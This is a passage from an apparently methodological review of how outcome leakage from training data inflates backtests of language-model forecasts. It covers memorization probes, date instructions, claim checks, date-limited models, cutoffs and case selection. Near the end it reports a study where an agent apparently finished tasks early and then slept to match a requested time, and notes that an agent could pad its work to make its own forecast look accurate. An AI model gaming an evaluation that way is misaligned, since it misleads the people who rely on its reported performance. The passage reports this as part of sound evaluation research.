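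Recall matters only if it affects the forecast. Gao and colleagues found that the link between headline readings and returns was more than twice as strong at a propensity of one as at zero. This indicates leakage but doesn't measure how much it inflates the backtest.

The stronger link could also have another cause, since dramatic news about well-known companies may be easier to interpret. The link is no longer significant after the cutoff, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because propensity is then almost constant at zero and the test had little chance of finding a difference. The fall in propensity to almost zero after the cutoff is stronger evidence of memory.

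Text completion checks whether a model has memorized a document. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, sampled 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the U.S. Congress between 1973 and 2016. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each description, asked for the rest, and counted only an exact match as memorization. The model completed 344 descriptions exactly, and 330 when told to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction.

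This is good evidence that the descriptions were in the training text, although a model might guess the end of a formulaic one. It does not show that the model remembered what happened to the bills, because the descriptions state only each bill's purpose. A model could likewise recite a project's business case without knowing when the project finished. Failure to complete a text does not rule out leakage either, as Ludwig and colleagues note, because a model may have learned from a document without memorizing the wording.

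They also asked GPT-4o to predict from the description whether each bill had passed, and it was right for 91.2% of House bills and 92.5% of Senate bills. They attribute this accuracy to leakage. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. The model did slightly worse than that, so its accuracy is not evidence that it recalled the outcomes.

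Arunkumar and colleagues address this baseline problem by giving the same date-only questions to models that cannot have learned the answers. Their question about growth of more than 2% covered 100 quarters. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen strong-growth quarter higher than a randomly chosen weak-growth quarter, so random guessing yields 0.5. A small model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.64 overall, and about 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which its training data could not have covered. It may have scored above 0.5 because the general patterns it had learned about dates and periods happened to match the outcomes.

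A score of 0.64 therefore does not prove that a model remembered the outcomes. The seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them beat the date-limited models, which scored 0.48 as a set, with each question going to a version trained only on earlier text. Some of that advantage may come from ability rather than memory. A small model from the same date-limited family, whose training text ran past the outcomes, also scored 0.64. The modern models' leads over this small model were no longer significant after Arunkumar and colleagues corrected for seven comparisons.

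In another probe, Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. One set of date-limited models scored 0.79 on decisions they could not have known about. The researchers could not explain this score, so they drew no conclusions from the probe. Asking a model whether named public projects finished late can also produce a misleading score. If most of the projects did, a model that always expects delays will appear to remember them.

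### What an evaluator with 50 projects could detect

Suppose an evaluator has 50 past projects and asks a model for the probability that each one finished on schedule. In the most favourable split, 25 projects ended before the model's cutoff and 25 after it, and the evaluator has a good clean control. The power floors from difference-in-differences then give a rough idea of what the evaluator could learn from the scores.

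The standard error of a difference between two averages is proportional to √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) for groups of size n₁ and n₂. That factor is 0.068 for Zhang and Stadie's 265 and 1,207 questions and 0.283 for two groups of 25, about 4.2 times as large. With groups of 25, their floors of 0.046 to 0.098 would rise to between 0.19 and 0.41. Since always answering 50% scores 0.25, leakage could remove most of a mediocre forecaster's error without producing a significant result.

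The same scaling shows how many projects, split evenly around the cutoff, the evaluator would need to detect the effects that Zhang and Stadie measured:

| Effect to detect | Size | Projects needed at the lowest floor | Projects needed at the highest floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's step at its cutoff | 0.078 | 300 | 1,400 |
| Twin models, 64 documents per question | 0.063 | 460 | 2,100 |
| Twin models, average over all questions | 0.024 | 3,200 | 14,500 |

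These numbers are probably too low for real projects. They are right only if project scores vary no more than scores on market questions, but projects rarely have a crowd forecast that could be used to adjust for their difficulty. Regression discontinuity would work even less well, because if the 50 projects ended at an even rate over five years, only about five would end within 90 days of the cutoff.

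Arunkumar and colleagues' forecasting test could detect smaller effects with only 50 quarters of data because both sides of the comparison used the same statistical model, so most of the errors were shared and cancelled out. Two language models that estimate projects independently would share much less of their error.

Direct probes are more useful at this scale. The evaluator can give the model only each project's name and start date and ask when it finished, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. If the model gave correct dates for ten projects whose plans had promised different ones, that would be strong evidence of leakage, without any comparison of average scores. If it recalls none of the 50, it could still recall as many as about 6% of similar projects (the upper limit of a 95% interval), and even that few could matter if they were notorious overruns.

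Comparing the model with date-limited ones on yes-or-no questions is also feasible. Arunkumar and colleagues used 100 quarters, and their margins of error on differences in AUC were around 0.15. With 50 projects, the margins would grow to about 0.21. Six of their seven modern models led the date-limited ones by 0.27 or more, so 50 projects would probably be enough to detect recall that strong.

The evaluator can then score the backtest with and without the projects the model recalled. If the score gets much worse without them, leakage is a plausible reason, but famous projects may differ from the rest in other ways. Evidence leakage may still affect the remaining projects.

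## Telling a model to ignore what it knows, and training models on earlier text only

The easiest countermeasure against outcome leakage is an instruction in the prompt, such as "use only what was known before January 2023", which can be given to any model. For the county's records system, the tester would tell the model to plan as of 1 January 2022 and disregard everything later. The instruction deletes nothing from the model's weights, so it can succeed only if the model can identify what it learned from later text and keep that out of its answer. There is reason to doubt that models do this reliably, because in Ludwig and colleagues' test, such an instruction hardly reduced the number of bill descriptions that GPT-4o completed word for word.

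### The simulated-ignorance study

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction on nine models, three of them trained for extended reasoning. They used 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' stated training cutoffs ranged from April 2024 to January 2025. Of the questions, 201 resolved before the earliest cutoff, so every model could have learned the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model should have learned them. Li and colleagues told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023, asked each question three times and averaged the answers. They reasoned that a model would do equally well on both sets if the instruction worked.

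Without the instruction, the average Brier score was about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap, leaving about 0.07.

The remaining gap varied widely by subject. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where a difference of 0.111 remained. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. If the same is true of projects, the instruction may work fairly well for an obscure records system but fail for the notorious overruns that inflate backtest results most.

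The reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the other six, 0.086 against 0.064. When Li and colleagues also prompted every model to reason step by step before answering, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet when GPT-4o was used to check the written reasoning, it found no reference to anything after the simulated date in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the others'. Its labels agreed with those of human readers 94% of the time on a sample of 36 answers.

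Some violations were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 at 100%, citing the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of the accession. A forecast by Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge. The model noted that lasting ceasefires like the one in question are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point, and put the chance of one between Russia and Ukraine by 1 January 2024 at 4%. It may have drawn on training data showing that no ceasefire came, or only adjusted its starting point, and the reasoning doesn't show which.

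### How much of the remaining gap is leakage

Li and colleagues have good evidence that the later questions were not simply harder. In the first two weeks of each question, human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one.

Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. The questions came after GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024 but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which they give as January 2025 in this comparison and December 2024 elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen.

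This rules out difficulty as the explanation, but not recency. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text covered most or all of the quarter, so it would have given the model more background even if it contained none of the answers. Li and colleagues matched the two models on how far ahead they had to forecast, but not on how far each question was from the model's cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

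Recency also affects the main comparison. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would forecast from 1 January 2023, at most about 15 months ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones, so it should do better on the earlier set. Comparing against the human scores does not correct for this, because the forecasters had up-to-date news for both sets.

The gaps that Zhang and Stadie attributed to recency alone reached 0.061, not far below the 0.07 gap that remained here with the instruction. The two studies used different questions, models and scoring, so subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong. But if recency accounted for 0.05 of the gap both with and without the instruction, for example, leakage would have fallen from about 0.08 to 0.02, and the instruction would have removed three quarters of it rather than half.

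Some leakage probably remained. With the instruction in place, GPT-5.1's quarterly Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its later cutoff. Recency should have raised the scores gradually, and harder questions should have raised both models' scores at the same time. The 52% is still likely too high an estimate of the share of leakage that survives an instruction.

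### Which knowledge resists suppression

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests three types of knowledge separately. The 675 factual items are direct questions about something that changed after the simulated cutoff. The 303 semantic items are about the meaning of a word that has since gained a new one. The 689 counterfactual items are about an event that was altered by a later event the question doesn't mention. The averages below cover DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. The ranges for the two reasoning models come from two wordings of the instruction.

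| Type | Example | Average success | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Who is the U.S. president, as of 2022? | 82.5% | 84–85% | 89–90% |
| Semantic | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% | 67% | 57–62% |
| Counterfactual | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% | 70–72% | 48–53% |

Models had the most trouble ignoring what they knew on the counterfactual items. With a cutoff in 2018, a model should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, as scheduled, because it cannot know about the pandemic that moved them to 2021. The three models without extended reasoning usually still gave the actual date. Plan estimates are most like these items, because the model has to disregard an event it isn't asked about, such as a supplier's delay, and everything that followed from it.

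The reasoning models did far better on these items, whereas in Li and colleagues' study they had the larger gaps. A difference between the tasks may explain this. The Olympics question has two answers, one for each state of knowledge, so a model can work out that the older one fits a 2018 cutoff even while remembering the actual date. A forecasting question has no such ready-made answer, so the model must estimate the probability it would have stated if it had never learned the outcome.

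For plans, the equivalent of "2020" is the announced completion date, which could be misleading. If the county had promised to go live after 12 months, a model that followed the instruction well might answer 12, even though its own estimate would have been 18. The instruction would then make the model look more optimistic than it is.

### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

Instead of trusting a model to respect the date, a tester can check the reasons it gives. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's rationale into single claims and look up the earliest date on which each could have been publicly known. A claim counts as leaked if that date is later than the as-of date. They then measure each claim's influence on the forecast by running the model again with different subsets of the claims. This influence is a Shapley value, the average change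 a claim makes over all the orders in which one could add the claims. Ignoring the direction of each influence,

leakage rate = influence of leaked claims ÷ influence of all claims

Suppose a model gives three reasons for its estimate of the county's project: comparable systems took about two years (influence 0.5), the contract covers twelve offices (0.2), and the supplier was six months behind by March 2023 (0.3). Only the last reason contains leaked information, so the leakage rate is 30%.

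The same researchers built a forecasting procedure, TimeSPEC, around this check. The model searches for documents from before the as-of date and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervisor step rejects claims that it dates after the as-of date, the model searches again to replace them, and a second check follows. The final forecast uses only the task description and the approved claims.

They compared TimeSPEC with a plain date instruction on 1,942 questions that resolved before the cutoffs of all three models tested:

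| Model | Leakage rate, instruction only | Leakage rate, TimeSPEC | Brier score, instruction only | Brier score, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 1.8% | 0.195 | 0.161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.132 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.161 | 0.161 |

On 827 questions from after the cutoffs, the rate under the plain instruction was between 0.2% and 0.6%, so the measure rarely produces false positives.

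But the check covers only what the model writes down. Li and colleagues found a substantial gap in scores even though the reasoning looked clean, and the same problem can exist when the leakage rate is low. When Qwen3.5-35B reviewed its own reasoning without searching, its leakage rate fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its Brier score hardly changed, from 0.195 to 0.201. The leaked claims may have had little effect on the forecast, or the knowledge may have kept influencing it without appearing in the text.

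TimeSPEC's final step raises the same doubt, because a language model still weighs the approved claims. A model that learned of the county's delay in training could treat the supplier's inexperience as decisive. Every claim would still pass the check, because the inexperience was public before work started. Zhang and colleagues say that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge rather than removing it.

In a test on share prices, they asked Qwen3.5-35B to rank five stocks at a time by their returns over the six months from December 2019, when the pandemic disrupted markets. Random ranking scores 0.5 on their scale and perfect ranking scores 1. The model scored 0.704 with the plain instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. They regard the lower score as what an analyst without hindsight could have achieved. But even with TimeSPEC, leaked claims accounted for 12.2% of the influence on the rankings, and nobody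 knows how far above 0.5 such an analyst would have scored.

In a test closer to estimating a project's cost, the model estimated the salaries in 137 basketball contracts. With the plain instruction, the estimates missed by 36.5% on average and the leakage rate was 58.5%. TimeSPEC reduced the average miss to 30.5% and the leakage rate to 12.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model looking up comparable earlier contracts instead of using remembered figures. If they are right, a model that looks up comparable earlier projects might also lose little accuracy when a tester removes its leaked claims, but nobody seems to have tried this on projects.

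A high leakage rate is thus a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a low one does not clear it.

### Models trained only on earlier text

To keep later outcomes out of a model's training data, several groups have trained models only on text from before a fixed date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. They selected web pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't describe events of 2016.

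Teaching such a model to follow instructions could give it later knowledge, because the usual training examples come from present-day writers or models. Yan and colleagues therefore had a modern model turn documents from each year into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words. They then tested how well the models predicted the text of company news from different quarters. For the 2020 model, headlines became steadily harder to predict after 2020, as expected if it had no later knowledge.

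Training a model only on earlier text keeps later outcomes out of its weights, so there is no need to rely on the model following an instruction to ignore them. Outcomes can still leak through search results, the choice of cases or a project description written with hindsight. Yearly cutoffs are also coarse. The 2021 model would suit the county's project, which started on 1 January 2022, but for a project that started in November 2022 it would lack ten months of information that was available before the start.

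### Look-Ahead-Bench

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared ordinary models with Pitinf, a commercial model family whose knowledge is supposed to end in January 2020. Each model managed a simulated portfolio of five large technology stocks in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024. Holding the stocks would have returned about 25% in each period. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy's return was above or below that.

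| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |

Benhenda attributes the ordinary models' decline to memorized prices from 2021. The two smaller Pitinf models were as stable as the large one, which fits this explanation. But random trading and a mechanical rule, neither of which relies on memorized prices, also lost more than 10 points between the periods. With only five stocks and two periods, chance could explain much of the difference.

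DeepSeek's training cutoff may also be later than Benhenda reports. Benhenda gives July 2024, but Li and colleagues list December 2024 for an experimental version of the same model. If the later date applies, the training text covered most of the period that was supposed to be unseen, yet DeepSeek's performance declined the most. Benhenda calls the paper a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that ordinary models' trading results are unstable than that leakage caused the whole decline.

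### Why a small dated model cannot stand in

The openly released models trained only on earlier text are weak. The largest model in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) has 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and learned from a trillion tokens. It averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of similar size. Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding leakage reduces performance very little. Even if they are right, they compare their model only with other small ones, and people would ask far larger models to plan a project.

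Two of the model's limits matter especially for plans. It can take in only 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words, which is too few for the county's scope, budget and contract. Even after instruction training, it averaged only 31.3% on a test of whether models follow simple, checkable instructions. If it did not carry out a premortem when prompted to, a tester would learn little about premortems.

A language model's weakness matters less in some financial applications. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only on earlier text predicted stock returns about as well as leading models, and they judged the leakage in that task to be modest. They explain that a statistical model fitted on top of the language model can compensate for its poorer language comprehension. An estimate about a plan comes directly from the language model,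 with no statistical model to compensate for its weaknesses.

The tester wants to know whether a particular current model is optimistic and how it responds to a particular prompt. A stronger dated model wouldn't show this, because it would still be a different model. Similarly, Zhang and Stadie reject a retrained clean version as a reference because it would be too outdated to represent the model under test.

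Dated models are more useful for measuring leakage. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing them with ordinary models of similar size, but differences in skill can then be mistaken for leakage, as happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the control. Comparing two models from the same dated family reduces this problem. Yan and colleagues made this comparison on 61,290 company-day pairs. When the model's training text ended before the year of the headline, a one-standard-deviation more favourable reading of the headline was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure was 0.330 for the 2024 model, which could have seen the outcomes.

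A tester could run the 2021 and 2024 members of such a family on the same past projects. If the 2024 model came much closer to the outcomes, the cases would probably be prone to leakage. Finding little difference would be less informative, because small models tend to memorize less, as the Hubble experiments showed. A model several hundred times as large may have memorized a project that a model with 1.3 billion parameters did not.

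## Choosing cases whose outcomes came after the training cutoff

The simplest way to keep an outcome out of a model's training data is to test the model on projects that ended after its training cutoff. The tester can then use a current model without asking it to ignore anything. Whether this works for a project depends on when the training text really ended, when the project began and how long it took.

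### How far to trust a stated cutoff

Developers state a cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may start to be out of date. Paleka and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the model has learned nothing from after that date. The cutoff may apply only to the main round of training, while later rounds use more recent material, such as users' preferences between answers. For some models, including Mistral's, the developer states no cutoff.

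OpenAI's documentation gives October 2023 as the training cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When questioned, the model gave the same date and responded that it had no information about anything from November onwards. Paleka and colleagues then wrote in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, that the cutoff was November 2023. With this prompt, the model answered that the American and Chinese presidents had met on 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. Paleka and colleagues do not regard this as proof that the training data ran past October, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit that month and the model could have guessed the day.

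A tester can't rely on the cutoff date a model gives when asked. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding when models' training text ends, reports that this date may be too early. It also reports that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because each stage of training used text up to a different date.

Asking about recent events is more informative, but it can make a model's training cutoff look earlier than it is. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on the reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map in 2025. For one group of places whose change the models had learned, 12 of 16 models still gave only the outdated answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. A question that names the reform can bring out the newer answer. A tester whose questions include neither a date nor the reform's name could therefore mistake a period covered by the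 training text for one after the cutoff.

*ViAdminShift* notes that models' effective cutoffs are also often earlier than the reported ones, as with OLMo-2, whose Federal Reserve documents stopped a year before its reported cutoff. This error makes the tester exclude some usable cases, but it doesn't leak outcomes. The harmful error is training text that runs past the reported cutoff, because it contaminates cases the tester believes are clean.

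Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only cases whose outcomes came after the model's release date. A model cannot have learned anything after its release unless someone changes its weights. Developers cannot change weights that people have already downloaded, but they can change the weights of models available only through their servers, and *LLMLagBench* describes the release date as less reliable for those models. Paleka and colleagues are less worried, since nearly all developers give a model a new version name when they change its weights.

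FutureSearch, a forecasting company, writes in *Backtesting with LLMs* that small updates to a model after its training cutoff could add information, although the company's own tests have never detected this. The article gives the cutoff of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main model the company uses, as July 2025 in one place and June 2025 in another. A buffer of a few months would cover a discrepancy of that size.

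A system prompt can contain later information even if the tester leaves a buffer after the training cutoff or starts from the release date. According to Paleka and colleagues, the prompt on Anthropic's chat website reportedly included Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A tester can avoid this by calling the model directly and writing the system prompt. The release date of a named version is then the safer starting point. Paleka and colleagues report that the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, so using the release date rules out fewer months of cases than it once did.

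### News from before the finish

The training data of a model with a reliable cutoff of January 2024 can't include the July 2024 launch of the county's records system, but it may include the earlier report that the supplier was six months behind. If that report raised the estimate from 18 months to 25, the squared log error would fall by 87%. A tester who checked only that the outcome came after the cutoff would accept this result as free of leakage.

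Other people's forecasts can leak in the same way. Paleka and colleagues mention a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model trained on the site could copy the crowd's probability. For a large building project, the leaked forecast might be an auditor's revised completion date, and a model that repeated it would seem to have corrected the planners' optimism on its own.

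To prevent this, the as-of date must also come after the cutoff. One option is to question the model in the middle of a project. For example, the tester could give the model all the documents the county had by 1 February 2024 and ask how many months of work remained. The supplier's delay would be legitimate evidence. This tests how well the model revises a plan, but not whether it would have been too optimistic when work started. It also over-represents long projects, because the quick ones have finished by the as-of date.

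The alternative is to use only projects that started and finished after the cutoff. This preserves the original question about a plan at its start, but it severely limits how long the projects can be.

### What fits into eleven months

FutureSearch says that the models any reasonable forecasting system would use generally have training cutoffs within the last 12 months. A backtest of a current model can therefore use only outcomes from less than a year. FutureSearch considers backtests over a few months feasible, but says that going back a year or more would require the previous generation of models, with a drastic loss of quality.

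Imagine a model whose training text ends on 1 November 2025 and a tester who scores its estimates on 1 October 2026, 11 months later. In the middle of each month, five projects start that look alike on paper, and the model estimates six months for every one. In fact, one of the five takes four months, and the others take six, nine, 12 and 18. These are the 55 projects that start within the window:

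| Actual duration | Projects started | Finished by 1 October 2026 | Log error of a six-month estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11 | 7 | +0.41 |
| 6 months | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 months | 11 | 2 | −0.41 |
| 12 months | 11 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 18 months | 11 | 0 | −1.10 |

The average log error over all 55 projects is −0.36, so the estimates are typically 30% too short. The average over only the 14 finished projects is +0.14, which makes the estimates seem 16% too long. Most of the projects that overran are still running, so an optimistic model looks slightly pessimistic even without any leakage.

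A longer buffer makes this bias worse and the test less representative of real projects. If the tester leaves out the first three months in case the stated cutoff is wrong, only six finished projects remain and the estimates seem 31% too long.

### Making use of unfinished projects

The tester can reduce the bias by keeping unfinished projects in the data. Statisticians call these projects censored, meaning that their full duration is unknown but must exceed the time they have already run. If a project began eight months ago and is still unfinished, and the model estimated six months, the tester already knows the estimate was too short.

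The Kaplan–Meier method combines finished and censored cases. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each duration where a project finished, the tester calculates what share of the projects still running and under observation continued past that point. Multiplying the shares up to a given duration gives the estimated proportion of all projects that last longer than that.

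In the example, the tester could follow 35 projects for four months. Seven finished at that point, so 80% carried on. Another four months were not needed for the next step, which uses the 20 projects that were still running just before six months and that the tester could follow to that point. Of these, 75% carried on, which leaves 60% of the original group. The last step uses six projects, two of which finished at nine months, leaving 40%. These percentages exactly match the true proportions in the table, although only 14 projects have finished. The typical project takes nine months, so the six-month estimate is too short.

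The method can't show whether the remaining 40% will take 12 months or 18. It also assumes that projects started late in the window resemble those started early. Abandoned projects need separate treatment because counting them as censored assumes they would eventually have finished like the others.

It may be easier to ask for the probability that each project will finish within a fixed time, such as six months, and to score every project that started at least that long before the test. An abandoned project then counts as not finished. In the example there are 25 such projects, of which ten finished in time. A model that gave each one a 70% chance would have a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Scored only on the 14 finished projects, 12 of which took six months or less, the same forecast would get 0.15 and look quite good.

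Testers can also use milestones from long projects. The county's plan might have said that the first of its 12 offices would switch to the new system in month five. A tester could ask for the probability of reaching that milestone on time and learn the outcome within the window, even if the whole system takes 30 months. The milestones should come from the original plan, because someone who picks them afterwards may choose the ones that slipped.

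Milestones reduce the bias towards short projects but do not remove it. Early steps may go well in a project that later has problems, for instance when the staff start moving the old records. A model could therefore judge the first few months realistically and still be far too optimistic about the finish. FutureSearch similarly acknowledges that accuracy in its backtests, which use questions that last only months, does not translate directly to its forecasts of company results, which extend five years or more.

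### Cases that give away their own outcome

Even when every outcome came after the cutoff, the way a tester picked the cases can reveal how they ended. Paleka and colleagues call one form of this "logical leakage", as in the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday, and checked published forecasting datasets for it. A dataset that Halawi and colleagues released in 2024 contains only questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, and one of them asks whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been final until 2036, so anyone who knows how the dataset was made can answer "yes" without knowing anything about Sudan. At least 3.8% of that dataset's questions had been settled early in this way. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had been settled by August 2024.

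A late cutoff makes this problem worse for projects. Knowing that the county's system was finished by October 2026 implies only that it took at most 57 months. For a project that started on 1 April 2026, the same deadline implies at most six months. A model that was told to consider similar past projects and would otherwise have estimated ten months might lower its answer because of this limit alone.

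Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the tester could have verified every possible answer by the test date. The fixed six-month question meets this condition when it covers all projects that started at least six months before the test, whether or not they have finished. A question such as "How long did this completed project take?" does not meet the condition.

Questions written backwards from the news have a different flaw. The writer takes a reported event and asks, as if from an earlier date, whether it will happen. News reports cover things that happened more than things that unsurprisingly did not, so the existence of a question is evidence about its answer. Dai and colleagues (2025) generated questions this way for *Are LLMs Prescient?*, and Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers, simple programs that sort texts into categories, answered more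 than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

Many of the questions are also too specific for anyone to have asked at the time. One is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are like this, though they stress that this judgment is subjective. Dai and colleagues had added slightly altered questions with the opposite answer, so a question's existence reveals less about its answer, but the questions are no more natural.

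A tester writing a test case about a hospital wing from newspaper reports could make the same mistake by asking how likely builders are to find asbestos above the third-floor ceiling. Nobody would have asked a planner that unless the builders had found some. The question would also point the model to the cause of the delay, much as a description written with hindsight does.

Survivorship bias arises when cases that ended badly drop out of the data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. Journalists then write little about it, so nobody generating questions from later news will ask about its third-quarter revenue, which would be zero. The same probably happens with projects. A completed building gets an opening ceremony and a press release, while an abandoned one may get only a line in the next year's budget. A backtest based on completion announcements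 would therefore make success look too likely.

The best protection is to draw up the list of cases before anyone knows the outcomes. A tester could take every contract that a county signed in November 2025 and follow each one until it was finished or cancelled, or until the date of the test. A tester who starts later could instead use an archived register that listed projects as they began.

### A tournament with undecided outcomes

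The Kickstarter study mentioned at the start, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided these problems by collecting its forecasts while the projects were still raising money. The paper is a February 2026 draft marked not to be cited without permission, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal yet. But its main results are public in two university articles, Smelser's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (2026) and NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*.

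Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde chose 30 American technology projects that launched after the latest training cutoff of the models they tested. They took the live projects with funding goals of at least $10,000 that were closest to their deadlines, so the outcomes could not influence the selection. Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and decided which of two projects would raise more money. Each model compared every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons that produced a complete ranking of the 30 projects. The researchers finished collecting forecasts on 2 November 2025 and deposited them in a public archive before the results were known.

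They gave the same comparisons to 346 managers, who judged three pairs each, and asked three investors with MBA training to rank all 30 projects without using AI or a search engine. The rank correlation between forecast and outcome is 1 for a perfect ranking and about zero for a random one:

| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Most GPT-5 models | 0.67 to 0.71 |
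| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |

With only 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be chance. The difference between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so Smelser's description of the top models as significantly more accurate than the human experts is too strong for that investor. Gemini ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, but the size of its lead depends on which figure is used for the best investor. The draft gives 67% in its results section and about 60% in its introduction. Smelser and NYU Stern both repeat the lower figure.

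Leaked outcomes cannot explain Gemini's success, which makes the tournament much stronger evidence of forecasting ability than an ordinary backtest. But the tournament doesn't measure whether models are optimistic about plans, because a model that predicted ten times the actual sum for every project would produce the same ranking as one that predicted every sum correctly. The campaigns also lasted only weeks, and raising money is different from finishing a product on time.

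The same procedure would work for plans if the tester asked for durations and costs instead of a ranking. An organization could record a model's estimates on the day each project starts and store them where nobody can alter them. Short projects would provide the first results within months.

### Tasks that start after the estimate

Researchers can get results even faster by asking an AI agent (a model that can use tools to carry out work) how long its next task will take. The outcome cannot be in the training text because the agent hasn't done the task yet. Findings differ on whether agents underestimate the time they will need.

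Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents to forecast their runtime on 222 tasks, including exam questions, programming and automated research. They then ran the same tasks in separate sessions without a time limit. The forecasts were mostly too high:

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Average ratio of forecast to runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
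| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 |

The average ratios are geometric means, so large overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Fable's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6, Astra's by 2.9 and Sol's by 3.8. Forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual runtimes, so the agents were not simply answering 15 minutes every time. Each agent ran each task only once, and the runtimes also depend on the speed of the developers' servers.

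Separate sessions matter because an agent that remembers its forecast could adjust its work to match. In another part of the study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to work, and Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. In 14 of the 158 runs with classifiable transcripts, it appeared to finish early and then explicitly slept. If an agent had forecast an hour and then waited for the hour to pass, its forecast would look accurate.

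Garikaparthi also found that estimates were usually too long, but only for the two larger models. The median ratio of estimate to runtime was 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o. For two small open models it was 0.78 and 0.55 (OLMo3-7B), so their estimates were usually too short. OLMo3-7B overestimated easy tasks, but its estimates for the hardest ones were only about 0.4 times the actual runtime.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about budgets in *BAGEN*. They tested five leading models on a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repairs and 24 weeks of managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded a complete run, then replayed its beginning up to each step and asked the same model how much more budget it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Although the run had already finished, its outcome was only in the researchers'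 records, so the model could not have learned it in training.

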